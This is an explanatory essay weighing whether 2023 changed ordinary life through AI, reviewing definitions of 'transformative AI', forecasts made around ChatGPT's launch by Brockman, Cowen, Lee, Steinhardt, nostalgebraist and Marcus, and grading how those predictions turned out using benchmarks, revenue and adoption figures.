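# Was 2023 an incremental or a transformative year for AI in ordinary life?

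## What was the disagreement about 2023, and how could it be settled?

The American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that answers typed questions in ordinary language, on 30 November 2022. Around that date, people who follow artificial intelligence (AI) made very different guesses about the coming year. Some expected AI to change ordinary life in ways that anyone could see, while others expected small technical steps that most people would hardly feel. They gave these views in separate predictions and comments, mostly without responding to one another. Their views reflected a wider disagreement over whether AI had begun to advance faster in the 2020s than in the 2010s.

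### What existed at the end of 2022

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a neural network that developers train to predict text. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. During training, the network receives a stretch of text and computes the probability of each possible next word or piece of a word. A procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next word more probable. Once the network has trained on a great deal of text, the program can use the same calculation to produce new writing. It takes what the user typed, picks a likely next piece, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

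The best-known model of this kind before ChatGPT was GPT-3, also from OpenAI. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) described it two and a half years before ChatGPT's release. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, over 100 times as many as its predecessor GPT-2, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), a yearly survey of the field. Earlier language systems typically needed thousands of labelled examples for each new task, but users could give GPT-3 a task in plain text. If a user typed a few English sentences with their French translations, then another English sentence, the model would translate it into French. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, it scored 64.3% with no worked examples and 71.2% with a set of them. It struggled with some tests of reading comprehension, but human evaluators had difficulty telling its news articles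 from those written by people.

In 2022 the public also gained access to AI programs that make a picture from a written description. OpenAI let a growing number of people try its image generator, DALL·E 2, from the spring and dropped the waiting list in September. A rival company, Stability AI, released Stable Diffusion on 22 August and published the whole model, so anyone with a powerful enough graphics card could run it at home (Willison, 2022, *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*).

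ChatGPT followed at the end of November. OpenAI (2022) presented it in the launch post as a free "research preview" and warned that it sometimes wrote plausible-sounding but incorrect answers. The company had made it by training a language model from its GPT-3.5 series further for conversation. Human trainers wrote sample dialogues, playing both the user and the assistant, and then ranked alternative replies from best to worst. The engineers used these rankings to build a second model that scores replies, and used the scores to adjust the language model. OpenAI had applied the same methods to an earlier model, InstructGPT, which follows written instructions but was not built for chat.

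The first press coverage was interested but modest. VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* described ChatGPT as an early demo, and its headline already mentioned rumors of the next model. The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* quoted Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI, calling it an "early demo of what's possible".

### The course of the technology and its effect on people

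The two expectations answer different questions, though they sound like opposites. The first question is whether the technology is advancing gradually or suddenly, which depends on how large its latest steps are compared with those of earlier years. Test scores, model sizes and release dates can be used to check this. The second is whether the effect on people is visible, and answering it requires surveys, usage figures and statistics on work. Neither answer determines the other, so all four combinations are possible.

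Language models before GPT-3 are an example of gradual progress that hardly anyone outside the field had reason to notice. Brown and colleagues list half a dozen steps by which the largest models grew from 100 million parameters in 2018 to 17 billion in early 2020. Each step brought some improvement, and prediction error fell along a smooth curve as the models grew.

Progress can also be sudden without affecting most people's daily lives. In 2020 AlphaFold, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, scored above 90 on a 100-point scale in a recurring contest to predict the folded shapes of proteins. The structural biologist Venki Ramakrishnan called the result a stunning advance. It mattered a great deal to biologists but did not change how anyone else shopped, worked or wrote a letter that year.

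The image generators of 2022 come closest to being both sudden and visible. OpenAI gave 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users access to DALL·E 2 in March or April. By 3 November, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (2022), more than 3 million people were using it and making over 4 million images a day. Somebody who had read the papers would have seen a more gradual change. The timeline in OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) begins with the first DALL·E in December 2020 and includes two research advances in 2021 before the version that the public came to know.

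ChatGPT is the best example of gradual progress with a visible effect. OpenAI stated that the underlying model had finished training in early 2022. ChatGPT was trained with the same methods as InstructGPT, apart from slight differences in how the company collected its data. Specialists could see it as a modest addition to existing work. But most people had never had a free web page where they could type a question and ask a follow-up, and the number of users grew very quickly.

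This example counts against one argument on each side. A forecaster who expected people to hardly notice small technical steps overlooked the possibility that a small step makes an existing ability easy to use. It is just as wrong to infer a technical leap from public excitement, since people may only have discovered something a few years old. Two forecasters could therefore both be right about 2023 if one was describing the models and the other was describing the public. They contradict each other only if both are describing daily life or both are describing the technology.

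### Who the average citizen is

"Ordinary life" here means the life of the average citizen, defined as the median adult, who would be in the middle if all the adults in a country were ranked by how much AI had changed their lives. The mean would be a poor guide, because a small number of programmers or illustrators whose working days had changed greatly could pull it up while most people noticed nothing. The median also gives a simple rule: if fewer than half of adults have done something, the median adult has not done it.

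A year can upend the lives of students or translators while leaving the median adult's life unchanged, so a verdict based on the median adult does not cover those groups.

The answer also depends on which country's adults are counted. Most of the data on 2023 is American, and a world median would look different. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of people using AI at over 50% in some countries, but likely below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Microsoft's estimates for the second half of 2025, summarised in The Decoder's *UAE leads with 64% AI adoption rate*, are 64% for the United Arab Emirates, 28.3% for the United States, 14.1% for developing and emerging economies together, and 16.3% for the world. The Decoder gives the world figure as a share of the total population, while Hindustan Times' *Which countries are adopting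 AI the fastest?* (2026) describes the same data as monthly use among people of working age, which makes the figure somewhat less impressive.

Either way, three years after ChatGPT appeared, most people in the world were not using generative AI (the kind that produces text or images) in a typical month. The share who used it was almost certainly lower in 2023. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026), a Gallup report on 37 countries, found in September 2026 that adoption still varied widely between countries. Findings about Americans in 2023 therefore describe a rich country with good internet access and should not be generalized to the whole world.

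The American figure of 28.3% also depends heavily on the question, which was about regular use. A poll that asks whether people have ever tried a chatbot will include everyone who typed in one question and never came back.

### Four tests

For that reason it helps to separate four signs that AI has reached an ordinary person, each more demanding than the one before.

| Test | What has happened to the person | Example |
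|---|---|---|
| Awareness | She has heard of AI chatbots | A retired bus driver hears about ChatGPT on the evening news |
| Use | She has tried one | She types in a question about her roses on her grandson's laptop |
| Changed routine | She does a regular task differently | A teacher now drafts his weekly letter to parents with a chatbot |
| Changed circumstances | Her job, income or a service she relies on is different | An illustrator loses commissions to image generators |

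In a given country, the median adult passes a test when more than half of adults pass it. A forecast that "everyone will be talking about AI" is correct if the median adult passes just the first test, while a forecast that AI will change how people live requires them to pass at least the third.

Someone can pass the fourth test without passing the second. The illustrator may never have opened an image generator, and a bank customer may find that a chatbot has replaced the person who used to answer the phone, whether he likes chatbots or not. This is one reason why surveys of users alone cannot settle the disagreement.

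Embedded AI, meaning AI inside a product that the user does not think of as AI, raises a related difficulty. Many people who would have told a pollster in 2022 that they had never used AI had relied on it for years in spam filters and film recommendations. But these systems existed before 2023, so they matter to the question only where they changed during the year.

The changes further down the table are harder to check. A pollster can establish awareness and use with one question each. Changes in routine are harder to measure because people differ over what counts as doing a task differently. Changes in circumstances are the hardest because people gain and lose jobs for many reasons, so researchers have to compare people whose work AI affected with similar people whose work it did not.

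### What "transformative" means

The word "transformative" causes the most confusion in this discussion. A journalist who previews a "transformative year for AI" usually means that readers will notice a difference. Professional AI forecasters can use the word to mean a far larger change.

That usage goes back to Holden Karnofsky, then writing for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this leaves much to judgment, he added more concrete conditions, any one of which would be enough. One was AI that could do, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks behind most of the world's full-time jobs or over half of its total wages, as both stood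 in 2016. He put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10% or more. He expected many people to find this forecast hard to accept, but even it covered the whole 20 years and not any single year.

Karnofsky's colleague Muehlhauser complained mildly in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it as describing a smaller change, perhaps because of all the talk of a "4th industrial revolution". To show the scale of change it meant, he charted six measures of human well-being and power across recorded history. These measures changed much more after the industrial revolution than around the Black Death or the two world wars.

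Other authors have defined the idea in numbers. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), an expert survey, set the threshold at AI that replaces humans in at least half of all economically useful work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, mentions a tenfold acceleration in economic growth as a common yardstick. Such an acceleration would be obvious without a survey, since an economy growing by 3% a year doubles in about 23 years, while one growing by 30% doubles in less than three.

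*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) tries to map the wide range of meanings between the newspaper's sense of "transformative" and Karnofsky's by distinguishing three levels. "Narrowly transformative" AI could change one domain, such as warfare or education, as nuclear weapons changed war. "Transformative" AI could change most important aspects of life, as electricity did. "Radically transformative" AI would match the agricultural or industrial revolution. All three levels require change that is practically irreversible, which one can rarely judge within twelve months. ChatGPT's effect on the homework essay is a plausible example of narrowly transformative change, but nobody writing in December 2023 could have known whether schools would find a way to reverse it. The paper also lists looser uses of the word, including a 2018 White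 House statement that AI was "quickly transforming American life". By that standard, the transformation was well under way before GPT-3 existed.

All of these definitions concern effects. LessWrong's *Transformative AI*, an entry on a discussion site where many AI forecasters write, explains that "transformative AI" refers to a system's effects on the world, while "artificial general intelligence" and "superintelligent AI" refer to its capabilities. So a high test score alone cannot make a year transformative in either the newspaper's sense or the forecaster's.

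Only the everyday sense of "transformative" is much use for judging a single year in an ordinary person's life. In that sense, 2023 was transformative if AI had changed the median adult's routine or circumstances by the end of the year (the third and fourth tests). In December 2022, a forecaster could have expected this and still thought that transformative AI, as Karnofsky defined it, was decades away.

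## Why did some people expect 2023 to change ordinary life?

On 31 December 2022, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, predicted on Twitter that 2023 would make 2022 look like "a sleepy year for AI advancement & adoption". NAB Amplify, a broadcasting trade website, repeated his prediction and forecast "industry-transforming breakthroughs" in music, video animation, coding and translation. The journalist Kelsey Piper also repeated it in a January 2023 Vox article. She described ChatGPT as the first language model that millions of people had adopted, and thought it might end student essays.

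Brockman made two predictions in a single sentence, one about the technology ("advancement") and one about its use ("adoption"), without giving reasons. Other forecasters explained their predictions, and most of them, unlike Brockman, had no AI product to promote.

### What the forecasters expected

Some of the boldest language came from journalism. Nieman Lab's *The year AI truly arrives and with it the reckoning* (2022) said ChatGPT would "look primitive" beside what could arrive as soon as 2023. Slashdot's *What Will Technology Do in 2023* summarised a more specific forecast by the lead technology writer of the New York Times, who thought it very likely that readers would soon have a chatbot able to digest a 100-page document and pick out the parts they needed.

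*What to Expect in 2023 in AI* (2022), published on 14 December by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), gave four professors' expectations for the year. Chris Manning expected cleaner training data and more efficient models. Percy Liang thought video would be the next big subject, and that viewers might become unable to tell whether a person or a computer had made a clip. Fei-Fei Li expected more companies to enter the field. Russ Altman warned that he expected a "shocking rollout of AI way before it's mature". Of the four, he said the most about what the public would encounter.

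In a Bloomberg column that TechCentral republished on 24 January 2023, the economist Tyler Cowen argued that language models "can make leaps", whereas cars and most other products improve modestly each year. His example of sudden progress was AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that became the best chess player in history after playing against itself for about four hours. He admitted that language models could not match this pace, because they deal with a more open world and need continuing investment. He thought many people were "in for a shock", but he was writing about the next five years and did not expect mass unemployment.

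The earliest of these forecasts dates from August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo wrote an imagined history of 2022 to 2026, working out each year from the one before. In his 2022, companies turn large models into chatbots that are fun but erratic, and people pay to talk to them although they are of little use for anything important. In his 2023, the largest models have about half a trillion parameters and cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. Public excitement is enormous, and investors pour money into new apps, most of which do not work yet. The excitement fades in 2024, and AI has no detectable effect on economic growth.

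Scott Alexander later judged that Kokotajlo had got nearly everything right. In *Introducing AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander lists the misses, including two events that came earlier than Kokotajlo predicted. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, not in mid-2024, and AI first beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in late 2022, not in 2025. The expected rise in AI propaganda did not happen. Kokotajlo also admitted that he had expected the public models of December 2022 to be somewhat better than they were. His forecast shows that someone could expect a year of great excitement about AI without expecting most of the products to be useful.

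People who expected 2023 to change ordinary life argued that bigger models kept gaining abilities, anyone could now use one, competition would speed up releases, and earlier forecasts had been too low.

### Bigger models and the approach of GPT-4

Cowen wrote that GPT-2 in 2019 had not impressed him, GPT-3 in 2020 had intrigued him, and ChatGPT impressed him greatly. GPT-4 was coming, perhaps in the first half of 2023. He also reported that ChatGPT had received a D on an undergraduate exam in labour economics, while an unreleased model from Anthropic, a rival start-up, had passed a graduate exam in law and economics under blind grading. These results suggest that a better model than the one the public was using already existed, though they cannot show how fast models were improving because the exams were different.

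The blogger Logan Zoellner went much further, claiming around the turn of the year that AI had passed the intelligence of an average person in 2022. He cited a score in the 52nd percentile on the SAT (the American college entrance test), a slightly below-average result on an IQ test, and examples from programming, drawing, music and games. He then imagined a GPT-4 with 1,000 times the parameters and training compute of GPT-3. He reasoned that it would be superhuman if GPT-3 was already about as intelligent as an average person and GPT-4 improved on it as much as GPT-3 had improved on GPT-2.

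Zoellner's readers objected to both parts of his argument. One calculated that properly training a model of 100 trillion parameters would cost over two million times as much as training Gopher, a large DeepMind model. Another had heard that GPT-4 would have fewer than one trillion parameters. Critics also said that Zoellner had picked the best examples for his comparison with the average human. Programming contests suit a machine unusually well because the tasks come with exact descriptions and ready-made tests. ChatGPT could follow a chain of simple inferences and still end with an obviously wrong answer, and one reader found that it made errors every time he asked it to explain how to add 237 and 465. Another suggested that a better test would be whether an AI could do the work of a secretary, who must reliably handle basic tasks that are slightly different each time.

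Zoellner also had defenders. One wondered whether the critics had ever asked a person of modest intelligence the same questions. Another pointed to the Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903, which flew a few hundred feet and soon broke, although historians still date the invention of the aeroplane to that year. That comparison may well be fair to the technology, but nobody could travel anywhere in that aeroplane, and the question here is how much AI changed its users' ordinary lives. The secretary test is more relevant to that question than an exam percentile, because people can hand over a task only if the result is reliable enough to use.

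The argument's prediction that the next model would be better did not depend on superhuman machines, and it held up well. OpenAI added GPT-4 to the paid version of ChatGPT in March 2023 (GZERO Media, *2023*, 2023), and the new model clearly outscored the old one. The higher scores did not show how many people would notice the improvement.

### A chat window that anyone could use

One argument was that AI had become easier to use. Most people had been held back by the lack of a simple way to try a model, so wider use did not require better models. More than a million people tried ChatGPT within days of its launch, which OpenAI had not expected. According to TIME's *What to Expect From AI in 2024*, the company's head of sales learned shortly before the launch that it would quietly release a "low-key research preview" that would not affect sales. A year later, TIME put the number of users at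 over 180 million.

OpenAI had already removed the barrier in November 2022, which weakens this as a reason to expect a dramatic 2023. Writing on 20 December in *Top 7 AI Predictions for 2023*, the newsletter writer Alberto Romero (2022) predicted that GPT-4 would appear in 2023 and be much better than ChatGPT, but would cause less of a sensation because performance is not the main thing that makes people interested. On this view, the new year could bring many more users, but a better model would not surprise the public as much as ChatGPT had.

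ChatGPT's ease of use also made it easier to get wrong answers from it. Timothy Lee, a technology journalist, described several in *I can't stop thinking about the implications of ChatGPT*, which he wrote for Full Stack Economics in December 2022. When he asked for directions from his neighbourhood in Washington to Dulles Airport, ChatGPT named approximately the right streets but swapped the left and right turns. When he asked for a prime number within a certain range, it gave him one that is divisible by three. He observed that nobody would want an AI tax preparer that gets their taxes wrong 5% of the time.

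Chatbots reduced the skill needed to ask a question, but users still had to be able to check the answer. Checking is easier in some kinds of work than in others. Cowen thought that correcting a model's computer code was often quicker than writing the code from scratch, and a person can judge a draft letter by reading it. A driver, by contrast, discovers that directions are wrong while following them. People therefore seemed likely to try chatbots quickly and to change their routines first in writing and programming.

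Cowen, an economics professor, wrote that language models had already become integral to the work of many people he knew. His acquaintances were not representative of the population, however, and one of the three groups he divided them into had not yet heard of language models.

### Competition and money

Lee compared the release of ChatGPT with Steve Jobs's presentation of the iPhone in January 2007. Anyone who watched Jobs could see at once what the phone was good for, and it soon attracted imitators and created a large market for apps. Lee expected ChatGPT to have a similar effect, with Google and Amazon scrambling to match it and start-ups applying the technology to law, accounting, design and tutoring. Similar reasoning led Li to expect new entrants and Altman to worry that an "over-zealous industry" would release immature products.

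By the end of 2023, according to GZERO Media, Google had released Bard, Microsoft had launched Bing Chat and Anthropic had introduced Claude. OpenAI had also begun to charge $20 a month for the best version of ChatGPT. TIME counted this race between companies among the events that would have been extremely difficult to anticipate a year earlier. That overstates the difficulty, since Lee had described the race in December 2022.

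A race between companies has less certain benefits for ordinary people. Someone who tried ChatGPT in January gained something from a choice of similar chatbots in December, but much less than from ChatGPT itself. Competition matters more when it brings AI into products that people already use, such as search engines.

The iPhone comparison also supports a slower timetable than it first seems to. Apple did not open its App Store until July 2008, a year and a half after Jobs's presentation. The iPhone changed ordinary life little in 2007, but it would have been wrong to dismiss it for that reason.

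Lee also had a less encouraging precedent in mind, the self-driving car. When he first wrote about the technology in 2008, he thought it was decades away, and by 2017 he expected large-scale use within a few years. Then progress seemed to slow. Engineers had found it fairly easy to build a car that handled 99% of trips, but human drivers set a much higher standard, with only about one fatal crash in every 100 million miles. Lee considered generative AI more promising because programmers were already using it at work, in the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. He could imagine the first rush of products leading either to success like the smartphone's or to disappointment like that of the self-driving start-ups.

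### Forecasters who had guessed too low

People who expected a big year could also point out that recent forecasts of AI had been too cautious. The best evidence came from a contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, and his research group started in August 2021. They asked professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025, with a prize pool of $5,000 per question.

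One of the four was MATH, a set of mathematics competition problems in which the model must work out the answer instead of choosing from a list. The best score at the time was 6.9%. The forecasters predicted 12.7% for June 2022 and a little over 50% for 2025, which Steinhardt found surprisingly high. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reported that the actual result for June 2022 was 50.3%.

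Google's model Minerva achieved this score, and the result came out on the day the question closed. If it had come out a day later, the record for the contest at closing would have been around 7%, and the forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic. The size of their error for 2022 is therefore partly due to chance timing. It matters more that AI reached 50% about three years before they expected.

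On the other three benchmarks the errors were smaller, and one of them went the other way:

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in video) | 73.0% | Somewhat higher than forecast |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (recognising pictures altered to fool the system) | 70.4% | Somewhat lower than forecast |

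The exception tests whether a system keeps working when somebody tries to make it fail. This is relevant to daily life because ordinary users need robustness as well as ability. Scores for ability had risen faster than expected, while this score for robustness had risen more slowly.

Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters had done a poor job. Hypermind's software limited how wide a range of outcomes they could enter. But he had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, which used software without that limit. Samotsvety put the chance of a score above 50.3% even by 2026 at only about one in four. Steinhardt suspected that most AI researchers would have guessed lower still, though he had no advance predictions from them to confirm this. He recalled someone telling his group that MATH was pointless because the problems were too far beyond any model.

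A larger study found the same tendency. Between June and October 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 subject experts and "superforecasters", generalists with a proven record of accurate prediction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares their forecasts with the outcomes of 38 questions resolved by mid-2025. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, participants underestimated progress on three language benchmarks, MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, and the superforecasters underestimated it the most.

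A forecaster in December 2022 should not necessarily have raised every estimate, as the next round of Steinhardt's contest shows. By June 2023 the best MATH score was 69.6%. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) compared the results with predictions from the summer of 2022, when Minerva was already public. His own prediction had been slightly too high on MATH and slightly too low on MMLU. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, had been a little more optimistic than him and did about equally well. Hypermind's forecasters were again far too low on MMLU, though not on MATH. So some forecasters had already corrected their mistake by the time people were making predictions for 2023, and raising the Metaculus estimate for MATH further would have made it worse.

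More recent forecasts have not been consistently too low. In a survey of 421 people about AI in 2025, the median forecast for FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found larger errors outside the benchmarks. Respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion, but the true figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

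The argument's main weakness as a guide to ordinary life is that none of the benchmarks in Steinhardt's contest measured what people do at home or at work. Forecasters who guessed too low on mathematics problems would not necessarily guess too low on changes in daily life.

### How the predictions turned out

The predictions about models and companies are fairly easy to check.

| Forecaster | Prediction for 2023 | What happened | Grade |
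|---|---|---|---|
| Romero | OpenAI will release GPT-4, and it will be much better than ChatGPT | It came out in March with higher test scores | Right |
| Cowen, in TechCentral | Chatbots will soon work together with search services | Microsoft launched Bing Chat | Right |
| Lee, in Full Stack Economics | Google and Amazon will scramble to match ChatGPT | Google released Bard; Microsoft, which he had not named, was quicker | Mostly right |
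| Li, for Stanford HAI | More companies will enter the field | New chatbots included Claude and Elon Musk's Grok | Right |
| New York Times, in Slashdot | A chatbot will very likely be able to summarise a 100-page document | Anthropic's Claude could take in a text of that length from May | Right |
| Liang, for Stanford HAI | Viewers may be unable to tell computer-made video from real video | Generated clips were short and usually easy to recognise | Too early |
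| Kokotajlo | The largest models will have about half a trillion parameters | OpenAI did not publish the size of GPT-4 | Unknown |

Several of these were safe predictions. Rumours of GPT-4 were already in the headlines, and Li would be right if just a few new companies appeared. Liang's prediction was riskier, and he qualified it with "may".

Brockman's claim about advancement is hard to judge. On the MATH benchmark, the best score rose by more than 40 percentage points in the contest's first year, which ended in June 2022, and by fewer than 20 in its second. By that measure, the first year was not sleepy. However, one benchmark cannot settle the matter, because a score already above 50% has less room to rise.

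He was right about adoption. ChatGPT was available for only about a month of 2022, and it had many times more users by the end of 2023. Altman's warning also came true in at least one prominent case, when Google's first public demonstration of Bard, in February 2023, included a factual error about a space telescope. Romero's prediction that GPT-4 would be the smaller sensation seems right, but he didn't say how to measure that. Piper wrote only that ChatGPT might end student essays, so nothing that happened in 2023 could have proved her wrong.

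Very few forecasters predicted that the average person's routine or circumstances would change by December 2023. Cowen wrote about the next half decade, and Lee imagined how a reporter might work "a decade from now". *Economics of AI roundup*, from the University of Virginia's Darden business school, welcomed the public's new awareness of language models but expected no effect on national growth or productivity figures in 2023. The optimists that winter had mostly predicted better models and many more users, which a reader could easily mistake for a prediction that life would change within the year.

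People who looked back in December 2023 also wrote mainly about awareness and use. The Ringer (2023) said AI had spread with "surreal speed", and Willison (2023), in *Stuff we figured out about AI in 2023*, called 2023 the breakthrough year for large language models. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, had good reason to claim more, but his *Be Prepared for Another Year of Exponential Growth* (2023) described 2023 as the first year in which such tools had meaningfully entered the "public vernacular". Deeper change was still a forecast in The Columbian's *Artificial intelligence in 2024*, which said AI had broken into the mainstream and that 2024 could be the year it became "fully enmeshed in our lives", unless the bubble burst first.

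## Why did others expect small steps and little practical effect?

A few weeks after ChatGPT appeared, the blogger nostalgebraist, in *gpt-4 prediction* (2022), expected GPT-4 to beat every earlier model but make little difference to anyone's work. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, was also cautious that winter because he thought the models were too unreliable to trust. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, was cautious because he had often seen people misjudge an impressive AI demonstration.

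### A machine without instructions

Nostalgebraist did not try to guess GPT-4's test scores. Research on earlier models had shown that abilities appeared in no obvious order as the models grew. GPT-3 could translate well at a smaller size than it needed for fairly simple arithmetic, and no version could read Morse code. Nostalgebraist considered predicting that GPT-4 would also fail at Morse code, but decided against it because the result would show nothing important about the model or the forecaster.

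The blogger Nostalgebraist expected GPT-4 to do roughly the same kinds of work as GPT-3, in roughly the same amounts, for at least a year after its commercial release. At the time, some established companies used GPT-3 to write marketing copy or to produce training data for smaller programs. Start-ups sold tools built on it, mostly for copywriting and sometimes for coding. The prediction would be wrong if businesses got something fundamentally new from GPT-4, such as publishable novels or all the work of a junior software developer, and several industries changed as a result. It would also be wrong in spirit if only a high price prevented such uses.

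One reason, according to Nostalgebraist, was that OpenAI was very good at research but much less skilled at designing products, so it released its models and left customers to find uses for them. The other was that those customers did not know how to use the models either. Professional researchers had taken years to learn tricks that hobbyists already knew, such as asking a model to reason in steps. Nostalgebraist even claimed that GPT-3, if used as well as possible, would be more useful than GPT-4 was going to be in 2023.

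To explain this, the blogger imagined that OpenAI had discovered nuclear fission and was selling it through a control panel with thousands of mysterious knobs. Each combination of settings specifies a complete reactor, which OpenAI builds and turns on at the customer's expense when they press a button. The customer may then connect it to anything at their own risk. Sometimes a built-in safety system shuts down a promising reactor, much as ChatGPT refuses some requests. Fission is enormously valuable, but customers who bought it this way would struggle to find out what it was good for.

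Nostalgebraist argued that this objection still applied to ChatGPT, even though anyone can type a question into it, because OpenAI's chat training only hid the difficulty. In that training, people reward replies that sound like those of an imagined, extremely capable assistant, and the model learns to play that character. Ordinary software has fixed functions that a user can look up. If a user asks ChatGPT what it can do, it answers as the character would, and it may answer differently the next time. An office worker whose first attempt fails therefore learns little from the failure and goes back to other software.

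The fission comparison is weakest on the consequences of a failed attempt. Building the wrong reactor is expensive and dangerous, but a bad answer from ChatGPT usually wastes a few seconds, and the basic version was free. People could find uses by trial and error without understanding the model. Nostalgebraist conceded that the chat format would be "great as a driver of adoption", but gave this little weight.

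### What OpenAI earned

In a postscript, nostalgebraist proposed OpenAI's revenue as a test. The company expected it to grow dramatically in 2023 and especially in 2024. Apart from a few unusual cases, either that projection or the blogger's own prediction would come true, but not both.

Dastin, Hu and Dave (2022), in *ChatGPT owner OpenAI projects $1 billion in revenue by 2024*, had reported the projection on 15 December. OpenAI was a private company, and what the public knows about its revenue in these years comes mainly from journalists' sources and leaked documents:

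| Period | OpenAI's revenue | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $28 million | Total for the year |
| August 2023 | About $80 million a month | Monthly revenue |
| December 2023 | $2 billion a year | Annualized rate |
| 2024 | $3.7 billion | The company's forecast, reported in September 2024 |

Fortune (2023) took the first two figures from The Information, a technology news site, and noted that OpenAI was ahead of its projection. Wccftech's *Sam Altman’s OpenAI Aims To Earn $4 Billion In Sales In 2025* (2024) took the December figure from the Financial Times. That figure is an annualized rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, not the amount OpenAI earned in 2023. A rate of $2 billion implies about $167 million a month, roughly six times OpenAI's revenue for all of 2022.

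Ma (2024) reports in *OpenAI sees $5 billion loss in 2024 and soaring sales* that the figure for 2024 comes from documents the New York Times had seen. The figure was a forecast, but three-quarters of the year had passed when it became public. OpenAI would have had to miss it by more than 70% to fall below $1 billion.

The prediction failed by the blogger's own test. People used OpenAI's products far more than they had used GPT-3, and the company reached its target early.

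However, the revenue does not show that industries had changed. Of the $3.7 billion, OpenAI expected $2.7 billion to come from ChatGPT. ChatGPT's paying customers included companies, but a very large number of people each paying a small subscription for help with emails can bring in as much revenue as a few transformed industries. In the test, Nostalgebraist treated heavy use and radically new use as if they had to arrive together.

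The claim that no industries would be transformed held up much better. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so the year in question ended in March 2024. By then GPT-4 could not write a good novel on request or replace a junior developer. HunterJay, who works in robotics, later collected some of GPT-4's programming scores in a review of his own forecasts, *My AI Predictions 2023 − 2026* (2023). On SWE-bench, a test made up of real problems from software projects, GPT-4 solved 2.8% of the problems with a simple set-up that looked up relevant files, and 22.4% in April 2024 with SWE-agent, a program that lets a model search, edit and run code.

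Fixing fewer than a quarter of the bugs would be poor performance for a human developer. But GPT-4 achieved both the lower and the higher score, so the improvement came from a better way of using the model. This supports nostalgebraist's central argument that people did not yet know how to use the models they had.

Programming did change later. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) described a rapid evolution of coding assistants "over the last year or so", and HunterJay reported that by December 2025 an AI model wrote nearly all of his code. A prediction that large language models would never transform an industry would look much worse now than a prediction that they would not do so within a single year.

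Nostalgebraist's prediction that the kinds of use would stay the same was less accurate. Within weeks of ChatGPT's release, students were using it to write term papers and other people were using it to find things to say on the dating app Tinder. These uses had little in common with automated marketing copy.

### Answers that nobody could rely on

Marcus mentioned both of those uses in a December 2022 article, which Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, also published. He had never seen so much excitement about an AI system, and he expected GPT-4 to cause even more. "I guarantee that minds will be blown," he wrote. But he expected that researchers would then examine the model more carefully and find that many of the old problems remained.

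ChatGPT's main problem was that it made things up. It had claimed, for instance, that churros (sticks of fried dough) were useful in surgery because their small size allowed greater precision. Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, had temporarily banned computer-generated answers. Marcus did not expect a larger model to solve this. He had heard that GPT-4 would have essentially the same design as GPT-3, and he thought that design could not build an internal model of how the world works, so it could imitate knowledge without understanding anything.

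He made seven predictions:

| Marcus's prediction | How it turned out |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 will still make foolish errors that are hard to foresee | Right |
| Its reasoning will be unreliable, and people will not be able to trust its medical advice | Right |
| It will often invent facts, and users will easily get it to do so | Right |
| Developers will not be able to connect it reliably to other programs | Mostly right for 2023 |
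| It will not be a general intelligence that can drive a car or guide a household robot | Right |
| It will not reliably follow human values, and people will soon find hidden biases | Right |
| Large language models will be only part of the route to trustworthy general AI | Undecided |

OpenAI itself confirmed much of this when it released GPT-4, acknowledging that the model still invented facts, made reasoning errors and showed social biases. Language models continued to invent facts after GPT-4. In January 2026 Brooks was still writing about lawyers and judges who had received nonexistent precedents from language models.

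The fourth prediction is the hardest of the first six to grade. In June 2023 OpenAI introduced a feature that let GPT-4 send instructions to other programs in a set format, so developers could connect it to a database. But the instructions were not always correct, and Marcus's prediction included the word "reliably". In his later reviews, HunterJay thought it debatable in early 2025 whether AI models could usefully fill in forms and work with spreadsheets, and a year later he thought they clearly could.

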